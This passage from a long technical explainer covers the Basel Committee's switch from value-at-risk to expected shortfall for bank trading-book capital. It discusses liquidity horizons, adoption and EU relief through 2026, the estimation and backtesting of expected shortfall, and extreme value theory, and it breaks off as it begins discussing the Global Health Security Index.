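The Basel Committee proposed the move to ES in May 2012 and explained its reasons in more detail in October 2013. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists several faults in the ten-day VaR of 1996. That measure did not adequately capture credit risk or the risk that markets dry up, it gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk, and its use of recent data made required capital rise and fall with the market. The invented trade in the previous section, in which a trader met a VaR limit by selling crash insurance, shows the incentive to take on tail risk.

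Other complaints concerned the rules around the measure. Banks could decide whether an instrument belonged in the trading book, and some moved instruments to whichever book required less capital. The Committee also thought the rules relied too much on banks' own views of risk. Supervisors could in theory withdraw permission to use a model that performed badly, but switching to the standardised approach might raise the bank's capital requirement so much that the threat was not credible.

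A third consultation followed in December 2014, and the Committee adopted the new standard in January 2016, with a start date of 2019. In 2017 its oversight body moved the start to 2022 because of problems with the design. The Committee published a revised standard in January 2019 and later delayed the start to 2023 because of the pandemic. Using data from 37 banks, the Committee estimated that the 2019 version would raise market-risk capital by 22% on average compared with Basel 2.5. Market risk would rise from 4% to about 5% of banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which regulators base required capital.

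### How little the change of measure does by itself

The Committee set the new ES at the 97.5% level. It wanted a figure broadly comparable with the old one, and for a bell curve the two are almost identical. The ES of a bell-curve loss with mean zero and standard deviation σ is

$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{1-p}$$

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ is the height of the curve there. At 97.5% the cut-off is 1.96 and the height is 0.0584, so ES is 0.0584/0.025, or 2.34 standard deviations. The 99% VaR is 2.33.

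The table compares the measures for other distributions, including portfolios A and B.

| Loss distribution | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | ES ÷ VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| Student's t, tail index 3 | 4.54 | 5.04 | 1.11 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 10 | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| Portfolio A | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Portfolio B | 10 | 45.6 | 4.56 |

With a tail index of 3, the switch to expected shortfall adds only 11%. The increase is much larger for B, which can lose 1,000, so the reform works as the Committee intended for positions with a rare, very large loss.

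But the lower confidence level weakens the effect. At 99%, the ES of B was 109. Moving to 97.5% adds days with small losses or none to the average, so a loss of 1,000 on 0.1% of days contributes 40 to the figure instead of 100. For A, the new measure is below the old one, and a bank with capital of 6 could not cover the loss on any of A's losing days. In practice, a multiplier raises the capital requirement to make up the difference, as it did in 1996.

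### The calculation under an internal model

A bank with an approved model starts with a ten-day ES and adjusts it for how long each position would take to sell. Under the 1996 rule every position had a ten-day horizon, but in the crisis banks could not get out of many of them for months. The new standard assigns each risk factor a liquidity horizon of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days, which is meant to be the time a bank needs to sell or hedge in a stressed market without moving the price. Shares of large companies have a horizon of 10 days, and credit spreads of financially sound companies 40. The 2013 proposal included horizons of up to a year.

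The bank then calculates

$$\mathrm{ES} = \sqrt{\mathrm{ES}_{10}(1)^2 + \sum_{j=2}^{5}\left(\mathrm{ES}_{10}(j)\sqrt{\frac{H_j - H_{j-1}}{10}}\right)^2}$$

where H₁ to H₅ are the five horizons and ES₁₀(j) is the ten-day ES when only the risk factors with a horizon of Hⱼ or longer can move. Suppose a portfolio has a ten-day ES of 10 when everything moves and 6 when only the factors with a 60-day horizon move, and has nothing slower. The first term under the root is 100. The steps from 10 to 20 days, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60 add 36, 72 and 72, and the root of 280 is about 16.7. In effect, the bank sells its liquid positions after ten days and is stuck with the rest for another fifty.

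The formula keeps the square-root rule, which assumes independent losses, and sets horizons by broad category of risk factor, regardless of the size of the holding. JPMorgan's credit portfolio in 2012 consisted largely of indexes of financially sound companies. The formula assigns these a 40-day horizon, which would have doubled the portfolio's ten-day ES. But the bank held so much of some indexes that it was still losing money on them months later.

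### Using crisis data that is incomplete

The ES must reflect the twelve months, from a period reaching back to at least 2007, that would have been worst for the bank's current portfolio. Many instruments did not exist in 2008 or have no price record from that time. The bank may therefore calculate the stressed figure with a reduced set of risk factors that have long histories, and scale it up:

$$\mathrm{ES} = \mathrm{ES}_{R,S} \times \max\left(1,\ \frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}}\right)$$

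R is the reduced set, F the full set, S the stressed period and C the most recent twelve months. If the reduced set gives an ES of 8 in current data and 24 in the stressed period, and the full set gives 10 in current data, the result is 24 × 10/8 = 30. The reduced set has to be reasonably complete. The British rules require it to capture at least 75% of the variability of the full set, according to *FRTB regulation* by the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

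The scaling assumes that the missing factors get worse in a crisis by the same proportion as the others, and UBS's super senior tranches show how that can fail. Their prices barely moved before 2007, so they would add almost nothing to the full-set ES in calm data. The ratio would stay close to 1, and the calculation would miss the eventual collapse. The Committee dealt with this by putting all securitised products, including these tranches, under the standardised approach. It said in 2013 that it remained sceptical of banks' models for them.

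### Correlations and risks without prices

The new standard also limits how much credit a bank gets for diversification. The bank calculates ES once for all positions together and once for each of five risk classes on its own (interest rates, credit spreads, shares, currencies and commodities). Required capital is based on the average of the joint figure and the sum of the five. Two independent bell-curve risks with an ES of 10 each have a joint ES of 14.1 and a sum of 20, so the average is 17.1. The rule is halfway between the simple addition the Committee proposed in 1995 and the observed correlations it allowed in 1996.

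Under the 2019 standard, a risk factor counts as modellable if the bank can show 24 real prices in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 over the year. For each non-modellable factor, the bank must estimate the loss in an extreme scenario and hold separate capital, with little allowance for diversification. This is sensible, because a lack of price data does not mean a lack of risk. It is also expensive for banks, and a corporate bond that few people trade can fail the test even if the bank understands it well.

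The parts then come together as

$$C = \max\left(M_{t-1} + N_{t-1},\ 1.5\,\overline{M} + \overline{N}\right)$$

where M is the ES-based charge after the diversification limit and N is the charge for non-modellable factors. The bars again mean sixty-day averages. The multiplier is 1.5 instead of 3, and exceptions can raise it to 2. On top of this comes a charge for defaults.

The successive rules give these charges, in millions of dollars, for the $100 million holding, ignoring defaults. The calculation assumes normally distributed returns, one risk factor, 3% volatility in the stressed year, and enough time for the sixty-day averages to adjust.

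| Rule | Current volatility 1% | Current volatility 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 22 | 66 |
| Basel 2.5 | 88 | 132 |
| FRTB, horizon of 10 days | 33 | 33 |
| FRTB, horizon of 60 days | 81 | 81 |
| FRTB, horizon of 120 days | 115 | 115 |

Under the new formula, capital no longer rises when markets become volatile, unless they become worse than the stressed year. Capital for the most liquid holdings falls well below its Basel 2.5 level, and capital for the least liquid ones rises. Since ES and VaR differ here by at most half a percent, almost all of the difference comes from the stressed data, the horizons and the multiplier.

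### Where value-at-risk survives

Banks still test their models with VaR, partly because experts disagree on how to backtest ES. The 1996 backtest still applies to the bank as a whole, and each trading desk must now pass its own. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, must move to the standardised approach. An accurate model would have two or three at 99% and about six at 97.5%. Both tests still count exceptions without measuring the size of each loss.

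A desk must also pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the daily results that the risk model implies with those from the bank's own pricing models. The two series diverge if the risk model leaves out something that moves prices. This test might have caught UBS's treatment of mortgage tranches as corporate bonds, although perhaps only once the tranches' prices began to move.

The other VaR that remains is the default risk charge, a one-year VaR at the 99.9% level for losses from defaults by issuers of bonds and shares. Like the bonds in the first section, a single bond with a 0.05% chance of default within a year has a VaR of zero at this level, however large the holding. A bank with many such bonds would have a positive VaR, so the problem is most serious for portfolios dominated by a few large exposures.

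### Few banks use expected shortfall models

The rules have applied in Canada since January 2024. None of the five largest banks initially chose to use internal models, though one still planned to, according to Risk.net's *No Canadian banks using internal models as FRTB kicks in*. Japan followed in March 2024, and its three megabanks all chose the standardised approach. Securities dealers there had another year to prepare. Nomura, the largest of them, then put all its interest-rate desks on internal models and sought approval for its currency desks, according to FX Markets' *Nomura eyes FRTB models expansion for FX desks*. In Switzerland, UBS adopted the standardised approach, at least initially, according to *UBS takes standardised approach for FRTB*.

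Of these ten institutions, nine started without ES models, and only Nomura is known to have adopted them. *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024), by the derivatives trade association ISDA, reported that many banks with internal models under Basel 2.5 intended to abandon them. Banks that intended to keep them planned to cover only 15–40% of their trading book, compared with an average of 85% before. ISDA has an interest in lighter rules, but the decisions in Canada, Japan and Switzerland support its findings.

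The Japanese banks cited high costs, complexity and a lack of data, according to *Japanese megabanks shun internal models as FRTB bites*. The formulas make the complaint about complexity plausible. A bank needs ES for the reduced set in the stressed year, the reduced set now and the full set now. It needs each of these for the whole portfolio and for five classes of risk, at up to five horizons. That makes as many as 90 ES figures, though some combinations are empty. The bank must also keep price records to prove that each factor is modellable.

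Banks now gain less from this work than they did. Basel III, the wider set of post-crisis rules, includes an output floor that will eventually keep a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. A bank close to the floor gains nothing from a better market-risk model. But the standardised approach can also require a lot of capital. Market risk-weighted assets rose at three of the five Canadian banks when the new market-risk rules took effect, according to *Canadian banks' market RWAs spike on FRTB switch*.

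ES still affects banks that never calculate it, because the Committee used 97.5% ES to calibrate the standardised approach. The bank multiplies its sensitivity to each price or interest rate by a fixed weight and combines the results using fixed correlations. This resembles the covariance matrix of RiskMetrics, except that the regulator sets the matrix using data from stressed markets. The weights reflect the tails of broad groups of instruments, not those of a particular bank. For options, the bank also calculates its loss under a fixed price shock, so a trader who sells options that protect against much larger falls will show only a modest loss.

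Another concern in Japan was herding. If most banks use the same formula, positions for which it requires too little capital appeal to all of them, and they may crowd into the same trades. But fixed weights do not rise during a crisis, so the formula would not add to forced sales the way a rising VaR can.

### The position in December 2026

| Place | Start of the new rules | Internal models |
|---|---|---|
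| Canada | January 2024 | none at the five largest banks at the start |
| Japan | March 2024; securities dealers a year later | Nomura, but none of the three megabanks |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | UBS chose the standardised approach |
| European Union | planned for January 2027, with relief to the end of 2029 | allowed, with eased conditions |
| United Kingdom | planned for 2027 | planned for 2028 |
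| India | 1 April 2027 | the 2023 draft used a simplified standardised approach |
| United States | no date in the March 2026 proposal | ES kept, with changes to the Basel rules |

The European Union had written the FRTB into law for January 2025. The European Commission postponed it twice, to January 2027, after which it had no power to delay it again. On 4 June 2026 the Commission adopted a third act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which lets the rules take effect but softens them until 31 December 2029.

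Its most important provision is a multiplier for banks whose capital requirement would rise. Each bank divides its requirement under the old rules by its requirement under the new ones, then multiplies the new requirement by the result. If the old rules require 100 and the new ones 130, the multiplier is 0.77 and the bank holds 100. The bank recalculates the ratio every three months. In practice, each eligible bank can choose the lower of the two requirements. For a bank that used models under Basel 2.5, VaR and stressed VaR determine the maximum requirement for three more years.

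Several provisions loosen the conditions for internal models directly:

- A desk that fails the profit and loss attribution test can keep its model, because supervisors will use the test only for monitoring.
- A risk factor needs only two observed prices to qualify as modellable. The fewer the prices, the longer the horizon: a factor with five prices in the year gets 250/5 = 50 days, rounded up to 60.
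- Banks may calculate ES weekly instead of daily.
- The default model must assign a zero probability of default to governments and other issuers that carry no default charge under the standardised approach.

The longer horizon is a reasonable substitute for a separate charge, since it makes capital depend on how often the instrument trades. The treatment of governments is harder to defend as risk measurement. If a model assumes that an issuer cannot default, neither VaR nor ES at any level will show a loss from its default. The Commission's reason was consistency with the standardised approach, which already ignores that risk, and with several other countries that had made the same change.

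The act cuts the main component of the standardised approach by 10%. It also exempts some types of option from the residual risk add-on, a charge on the face value of unusual instruments. Charges on face value are crude, but, like the balance-sheet limits that UBS lacked, they don't depend on an estimate of the risk.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had three months to object to the act and could extend that to six, until early December. On 3 August both were still examining it, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026). By October the trade press was treating the relief as settled. If either body objected, the original rules would apply in full from January 2027, because the Commission cannot postpone them again.

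On 1 October Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported that the relief had so far done little to encourage European banks to use the internal models approach (IMA). Risk managers expected permanent reforms on American lines to increase model use only slightly, and on a limited number of desks, according to Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*. On 24 November Wilkes (2026), in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*, reported that the EBA might publish recommendations before the end of the year. A mid-October workshop had discussed possible changes to the attribution test and the default risk charge. On 3 December Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that the Commission would probably drop a rebate for the standardised approach from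 its final reforms. Dealers wanted a new allowance for diversification between asset classes.

American regulators re-proposed their version of Basel III on 19 March 2026 for a 90-day consultation. The proposal keeps ES but departs from the Basel standard in other respects, and the Commission complained in June that it did not make clear when the rules would start. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already follow the new rules, hoped in September that their own regulators might follow the softer American ones, according to Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*. India issued its final rules, also in September, according to The Tribune's *RBI issues final Basel III market risk capital rules for banks* (2026).

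### The argument over delay

The Commission justifies the relief on competitive grounds. Large banks trade with the same clients across borders, so a bank that needs less capital for a trade can offer a better price. If European banks face the full rules while American banks do not, business may move to the American banks without reducing overall risk. The Commission's announcement, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, presents the relief as temporary and consistent with its commitment to the Basel standards. The Commission also argues on technical grounds that some desks failed the attribution test for reasons that may have been unrelated to a faulty model, and that capital for non-modellable risks turned out higher than expected.

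The argument is strongest for banks with large trading businesses. For the average bank, the Committee estimates that market risk will rise from 4% to 5% of risk-weighted assets, which is unlikely to decide who wins a client. Because the average effect is small, the average gain in safety from acting sooner is small too. These averages are of little use for judging the effects on a bank whose trading book is large enough to make it fail.

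One argument against delay is that the weaknesses the Committee identified in 2012 remain in the rules most large trading banks still use. Basel 2.5 corrected the worst of the problem of measuring risk with data from calm periods, so Europe is not returning to the rules of 2007. But a bank under Basel 2.5 can still lower its VaR by selling insurance against crashes, and regulators still assume a ten-day horizon for most positions outside the special credit charges. The Commission itself begins the June act by noting that banks had too little capital to absorb their trading losses in 2008.

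The competition argument can also be repeated indefinitely, since each regulator can reasonably cite the others. Europe softened its rules because America might be more lenient, and banks in Canada and Switzerland now hope their own regulators will do the same. This leaves banks at a disadvantage in countries that applied the standard on time. A common minimum is meant to prevent this, but the Basel Committee has no power to enforce one.

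Delay also makes internal models harder to adopt. Banks need shared price data to show that their risk factors are modellable, and outside vendors have been slow to assemble it because so few banks use the models. The Commission gives this as a reason for easing the data test. Without the data, more factors count as non-modellable and banks using the models must hold more capital, so fewer banks have a reason to use them.

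## Whether expected shortfall can be estimated and tested

Under the new Basel rules, a bank with an ES model uses twelve months of stressed data. A year has about 250 trading days and ES averages the worst 2.5% of results, so an ES based on one year of daily results is an average of about six losses.

Suppose the six largest losses in the year are 4.0, 3.0, 2.6, 2.3, 2.1 and 2.0. Their average, the ES, is about 2.7, and the 99% VaR is the third largest, 2.6. If the largest loss had been 12, the VaR would still be 2.6 but the ES would be 4.0. A single day can raise the ES by half, and critics doubt that anyone can estimate such a figure reliably or check it afterwards.

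### How much data expected shortfall needs

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002), two Bank of Japan economists, found that ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. They repeated the finding in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (2005), but they weren't arguing against ES. The paper describes a concentrated credit portfolio and exchange rates under market stress as cases where VaR misses serious losses and ES is the better measure.

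ES needs more data because it depends on the sizes of the very largest losses, which vary most from sample to sample. Danielsson and Zhou (2016), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, worked out how much more. They assumed independent daily losses, historical simulation, a large sample and a tail index α above 2. At the same confidence level, the variance of the ES estimate, relative to the true value, exceeds that of the VaR estimate by a factor of

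$$\frac{2(\alpha-1)}{\alpha-2}$$

The variance of an estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the ratio of the ES variance to the VaR variance is also how many times more data ES needs for the same precision. The ratio is smaller for the two Basel measures, 97.5% ES and 99% VaR, because a 97.5% ES uses two and a half times as many losses as a 99% ES.

| Tail index | Extra data for 99% ES compared with 99% VaR | Extra data for 97.5% ES compared with 99% VaR |
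|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 2.5 times | equal |

The lower confidence level, which made the new measure less sensitive to portfolio B's loss of 1,000, therefore also made it easier to estimate.

For each case, Danielsson and Zhou then simulated ten million samples from Student's t distributions and divided the estimate from each sample by the true value. The table gives the range that contained 99% of these ratios.

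| Tail index | Sample | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 300 days | 0.61 to 2.46 | 0.54 to 2.64 |
| 2.5 | 10 years | 0.82 to 1.28 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
| 2.5 | 50 years | 0.91 to 1.11 | 0.89 to 1.19 |
| 4 | 300 days | 0.69 to 1.85 | 0.66 to 1.73 |
| 4 | 10 years | 0.86 to 1.19 | 0.86 to 1.20 |

With 300 days of data and a tail index of 2.5, a bank whose true ES is 100 could report an ES from 54 to 264. A later version of Danielsson and Zhou's paper gives a wider range at the 99% level, from 0.42 to 3.42 times the true ES.

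Danielsson and Zhou concluded that forecasts from samples of this size are "virtually indistinguishable from random noise" and that VaR is usually preferable. The first conclusion is too strong. The ranges above are 99% ranges, and the standard error in the 300-day cases is between about 20% and 40% of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 10 from a risk of 100, but not from a risk of 15. The case for VaR is also overstated, because the two Basel measures are about equally accurate in a 300-day sample at a tail index of 3, and ES is slightly more accurate at 4. Danielsson and Zhou put the average tail index of American stocks at 3.3.

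They also resampled the actual returns of American stocks from 1926 to 2014. With 300 days of data, the 99% range for a 99% ES was only 0.63 to 1.28, narrower than for VaR. But resampling reuses observed days, so it cannot produce a loss larger than the largest one in the sample and probably understates the uncertainty in ES.

All these results assume that the data are relevant to the future. More years of data narrow the range, but Danielsson and Zhou point out that new instruments and changes in the market make old data less useful. The choice of method also adds uncertainty. In O'Brien and Szerszen's crisis data, ES estimates for one bank differed by a factor of three between methods.

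A ten-day horizon makes the shortage of data worse, since a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods. A bank can use overlapping periods (days 1 to 10, days 2 to 11, etc.), but then a single crash day falls in ten of them and can produce all six of the worst results. With two years of data and a tail index of 2.5, simulated ten-day VaR estimates from overlapping periods ranged from 0.50 to 5.31 times the true value. Multiplying a one-day estimate by √10 gave a range of 0.68 to 1.91. The results for ES were similar. The Basel Committee suggested overlapping periods in 2013 but left them out of the next version of its proposal.

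### Multiplying value-at-risk by a constant

Danielsson and Zhou suggest that anyone who needs an ES could estimate VaR and multiply it by a constant. For a Pareto loss this is exactly right, because ES is then α/(α − 1) times VaR, as the first section noted. The ratio comes from averaging the VaR at level u, which is (1 − u)^(−1/α), over all levels from p to 1:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 (1-u)^{-1/\alpha}\,du = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{-1/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_p$$

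For a Pareto distribution, the ratio of ES to VaR is 1.5 at a tail index of 3, 2 at an index of 2 and 11 at an index of 1.1. ES is infinite at an index of 1 or below. Other heavy-tailed distributions approach the same ratio at high confidence levels. For a Student's t distribution with a tail index of 3, the ratio at 99% is 1.54.

But the constant depends on α, which the bank also has to estimate from rare losses. The usual estimate from the k largest losses has a standard error of about α/√k. If 25 losses give an estimate of 1.5, one standard error either way covers 1.2 to 1.8, which corresponds to a ratio of ES to VaR between 6 and 2.25. The shortcut works best when the tail is fairly light, which is also when ES adds little to VaR.

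Estimating ES as a fixed multiple of VaR also assumes a smooth tail. Portfolios A and B both have a 99% VaR of 10, so any single multiplier gives them the same ES, although their true ES figures are 10 and 109. A bank that took this shortcut would lose the benefit of the reform for the positions that motivated it.

### Why expected shortfall has no scoring rule of its own

A supervisor could use a scoring rule to compare two models' daily forecasts of the same risk measure over a year. The rule assigns each forecast a penalty once the actual loss is known. A measure is elicitable if, under some scoring rule, only its true value minimizes the expected penalty. The mean is elicitable because it is the only forecast that minimizes expected squared error.

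VaR is elicitable too. For a 99% VaR, the penalty is 0.99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 0.99 per unit on days with an exception and increases it by 0.01 per unit on all other days. These effects balance when exceptions occur on 1% of days, so forecasting the true VaR minimizes the average penalty.

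ES has no such rule. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved this in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009; journal version 2011). As Emmer and colleagues explain, the proof relies on the fact that if two loss distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must also have that value.

Two portfolios from the first section show how ES breaks the condition. Portfolio B and the portfolio that loses 109 on 1.5% of days both have a 99% ES of 109. Suppose a bank tosses a coin each morning to choose between them. It then loses 1,000 on 0.05% of days, 109 on 0.75% and 10 on 0.7%. Its worst 1% of days consists of all the losses of 1,000 and 109 and some of the losses of 10, so its ES is about 134.

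If a scoring rule for ES existed, a forecast of 109 would have the lowest expected penalty for each portfolio. It would also have the lowest for the coin toss, whose expected penalty is the average of the other two. But the correct forecast for the coin toss is 134, so no such rule can exist.

The problem disappears if the forecaster states VaR and ES together. Once VaR is known, ES follows from an ordinary mean:

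$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \mathrm{VaR}_p + \frac{E[\max(L-\mathrm{VaR}_p,\,0)]}{1-p}$$

For portfolio B, the average excess over 10 is 0.1% of 990, or 0.99. Dividing by 0.01 gives 99, and adding the VaR gives 109. Since means have scoring rules, a rule for the pair is plausible. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, constructed one for a VaR forecast v, an ES forecast e and a loss y:

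$$S = (1-p)\left(\frac{e^2}{2}+\frac{Wv^2}{2}-ev\right)+\mathbf{1}_{y>v}\left(e(v-y)+\frac{W(y^2-v^2)}{2}\right)$$

The indicator 1_{y > v} equals 1 on days with an exception and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to e to zero gives the equation for ES above. The rule works only if the constant W is larger than the ratio of ES to VaR, so for a Pareto tail with an index of 1.1, W must exceed 11. No fixed W is large enough for every distribution. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) removed this limitation and proved that the pair (VaR, ES) is elicitable under mild conditions.

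### Ranking models and testing them

Gneiting's result led many people to conclude that nobody could backtest ES. Acerbi and Szekely argue that elicitability matters for a different task. A scoring rule ranks models that forecast the same losses, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether each bank's model is acceptable. The Basel backtest of VaR counts exceptions rather than using a scoring rule. This is possible because, if the model is correct, the probability of an exception is known in advance. Acerbi and Szekely also cite a 2004 study by Kerkhof and Melenberg that had already tested ES and found the test considerably more powerful than one for VaR.

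They proposed three tests of their own. The simplest to use is

$$Z_2 = 1-\frac{1}{T(1-p)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{L_t I_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}$$

where T is the number of days, Lₜ is the loss on day t, and Iₜ is 1 if that loss exceeds the VaR forecast and 0 otherwise. A correct model gives 0 on average. If a bank forecasts an ES of 10 at the 97.5% level on each of 250 days, its losses on exception days should add up to about 62.5. Acerbi and Szekely suggest that the yellow zone start at −0.7, which corresponds to a total of about 106, and the red zone at −1.8, or 175. These thresholds hardly change with the shape of the distribution unless the tail is very heavy. A single loss of 1,000, which counts as one exception in the Basel backtest, would put this bank far into the red zone.

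Another test, Z₁, compares only the average loss on exception days with the forecast ES, so it needs a separate check on the number of exceptions. The third, Z₃, converts each result into its rank in the model's predicted distribution and uses these ranks to estimate ES again. It requires the bank to store a full forecast distribution for every day, while Z₂ needs only two numbers a day.

The table gives the probability that each test detects a faulty model in 250 days of simulated results, when the test wrongly rejects a correct model about 4% of the time.

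| Fault in the model | Exceptions at 99% VaR | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses are 22% larger than forecast | 37% | – | 52% | 25% |
| Tail index is 3, not 10, with the same variance | 7% | – | 9% | 31% |
| Tail index is 3, not 10, with the same 97.5% VaR | 25% | 73% | 29% | 63% |

The ES tests are better overall, but none is best for every fault. Z₂, which Acerbi and Szekely recommend as a test that can stand alone, barely improves on counting exceptions when the fault is only in the shape of the tail. Even the best test often misses a seriously wrong model, because a year contains so few large losses. Some of the advantage may also come from using the 97.5% level, where a test has about six exceptions instead of two or three. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2018) extends this idea by counting exceptions at several levels at once, which tests the tail without using ES. The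 test needs at least four levels for a clear improvement.

In *General properties of backtestable statistics*, Acerbi and Szekely (2017) conceded that ES cannot be backtested in a strict sense. They defined a strict backtest as a function of only the risk measure and the loss, with an expected value of zero when the forecast is correct. Tests of ES do not meet this definition because they also need VaR. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) noted that ES has no equivalent of VaR's sequence of exceptions, so most ES tests are indirect.

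This dependence on VaR can let a bank pass the test while understating its ES. Suppose the true 97.5% VaR is 7 and the true ES is 10, with a Pareto tail, and the bank reports 9 for both. Because the reported VaR is too high, about three losses a year count as exceptions instead of six. The losses in Z₂ then add up to about 62% of the expected total, and the bank passes easily. To catch this, a supervisor would also have to treat too few exceptions as a warning sign, which the Basel zones do not.

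A bank can still use the joint score to choose between its own models, and *Elicitability and Backtesting* describes how supervisors could use such comparisons in a three-zone system. In these comparisons, a model that correctly includes more risk factors will beat a simpler one, which an ordinary backtest does not guarantee.

Others have looked for a measure that avoids the difficulty. Kou and Peng, in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014), favour median shortfall, the median rather than the mean loss beyond a threshold. It is elicitable because it is VaR at a higher level. The median of the worst 2% of losses is the 99% VaR, so for portfolio B it is 10, and the loss of 1,000 again has no effect on the measure. Expectiles, which generalise the mean by weighting losses above and below a cut-off differently, are both coherent and elicitable. But Acerbi and Szekely object that an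 expectile can treat a share as a partial hedge for an option to buy the same share, although both lose value when the share price falls.

The Basel rules still test models with VaR, and in 2020 the trade press article *FRTB comes too late for Covid crisis* still described backtesting as a problem for ES. This is a real gap, but smaller than critics suggested in 2011. Supervisors could add Z₂ to the existing test without asking banks for much more data.

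### Whether a risk measure should ignore one extreme day

In the opening example, one loss of 12 raised ES by half but left VaR unchanged. An estimate is robust if it changes little when a small part of the data changes. In 2010 Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed that robustness conflicts with subadditivity. A subadditive measure built from quantiles has to give the worst losses at least as much weight as milder ones. Because the single worst loss can be arbitrarily large, it can then move the estimate by any amount. VaR is robust because it gives the worst loss no weight.

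Their concern is reasonable if the extreme figure is a mistake. A misplaced decimal point could double a bank's ES, and two banks with nearly identical data could report very different risks. Defenders of ES reply that a genuine extreme loss is the most informative observation in the sample, and that a measure of the tail should respond to it. This argument is stronger for bank capital, which exists to absorb such losses. A bank with six decisive numbers can also check each of them for errors, but it cannot recover information that its measure discards.

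One compromise is to leave the most extreme cases out of the average. Emmer and colleagues note that an earlier paper presented such a "modified" ES as both robust and coherent, although others had already shown that it is not coherent. Like VaR, modified ES can also miss tail losses. If the average for portfolio B stops at the 99.9% level, it excludes every loss of 1,000.

VaR can be less stable than ES. If the share of days on which portfolio B loses 1,000 increases from 0.1% to 0.11%, its 99.9% VaR rises from 10 to 1,000, while its 99% ES rises only from 109 to about 119. Which measure looks less stable depends on whether the error is in the size of a loss or in its probability.

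### Losses missing from both the data and the model

VaR and ES cannot reflect an event that is missing from both the data and the model. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, partly addresses this problem. It shows that the far tails of many distributions come to resemble a Pareto tail, so a bank can fit a Pareto curve to its largest losses and extend it beyond the worst one observed.

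Suppose 50 of 1,000 daily losses exceed 2, and the fitted tail index is 3. The 99.9% VaR is then 2 × 50^(1/3), or about 7.4, and the 99.9% ES is 1.5 times that, or about 11. With only 50 losses, the standard error of the index is about 0.4. An index of 2.6 gives an ES of nearly 15, and an index of 3.4 gives about 9. The range is wide, but plain historical simulation would have only one loss to estimate the ES from. *Extreme Conditional Tail Moment Estimation under Dependence* found that an ES estimate based on a Pareto tail was often more accurate in simulations.

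Extreme value theory cannot estimate a risk that past prices do not reflect. In the earlier example, a Pareto tail fitted to the calm prices of UBS's super senior tranches gave a hedged ES of about $750,000, far below the loss of $21.7 billion. The theory also does not account for different assets collapsing together unless the bank models that separately. Yamai and Yoshiba, in *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk under Market Stress*, simulated joint extreme movements in asset prices. They found that both VaR and ES may underestimate the risk of securities with fat tails and may miss the tendency of assets to fall together, though these problems were less severe for ES.

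Stress tests can include imagined events that have never happened. Taking the worst loss over a fixed list of scenarios is a coherent measure, since the worst loss for two portfolios together cannot exceed the sum of their separate worst losses. But the scenarios have no probabilities attached, which is also a gap in Taleb's proposal.

A bank could add a scenario, such as the housing slump in the earlier example, to its loss distribution with an assumed probability. Suppose its 97.5% ES is 10 without the scenario and the slump would cost it 400. Adding the slump raises ES to about 26 if its probability is 0.1%, but only to about 11.6 if its probability is 0.01%. The result depends heavily on a probability that no one can estimate from the data.

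The Basel charge for non-modellable risk factors does not require a probability, but it relies on the bank to identify each factor. UBS's VaR model left out American house prices, so such a charge would not have covered them.

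## Resilience scores before and after COVID-19

Governments also need to know how much a rare event could hurt them, but they have nothing like a bank's daily record of gains and losses. Many use resilience indicators, which are scores or statistics meant to show how well a society would withstand and recover from shocks. Some measure capacity, such as laboratories and emergency plans, while others estimate losses. The COVID-19 pandemic tested a prominent capacity indicator within months of its publication.

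### How the Global Health Security Index works

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released the Global Health Security Index on 24 October 2019. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. According to *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019), analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, answered 140 questions about each country using only public information. One question was whether the country had to test its emergency operations centre at least once a year. The answers feed into 85 subindicators, then 34 indicators and finally six categories.

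Each category score is a weighted average of its indicators, and the overall score is a weighted average of the six category scores. Within prevention, for example, immunisation counts for 19.5% and the oversight of research that could be misused for 14.4%, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The table uses country scores from Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, and the weights that reproduce the published totals.

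| Category | Weight | United States | United Kingdom | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | 83.1 | 68.3 | 55.0 |
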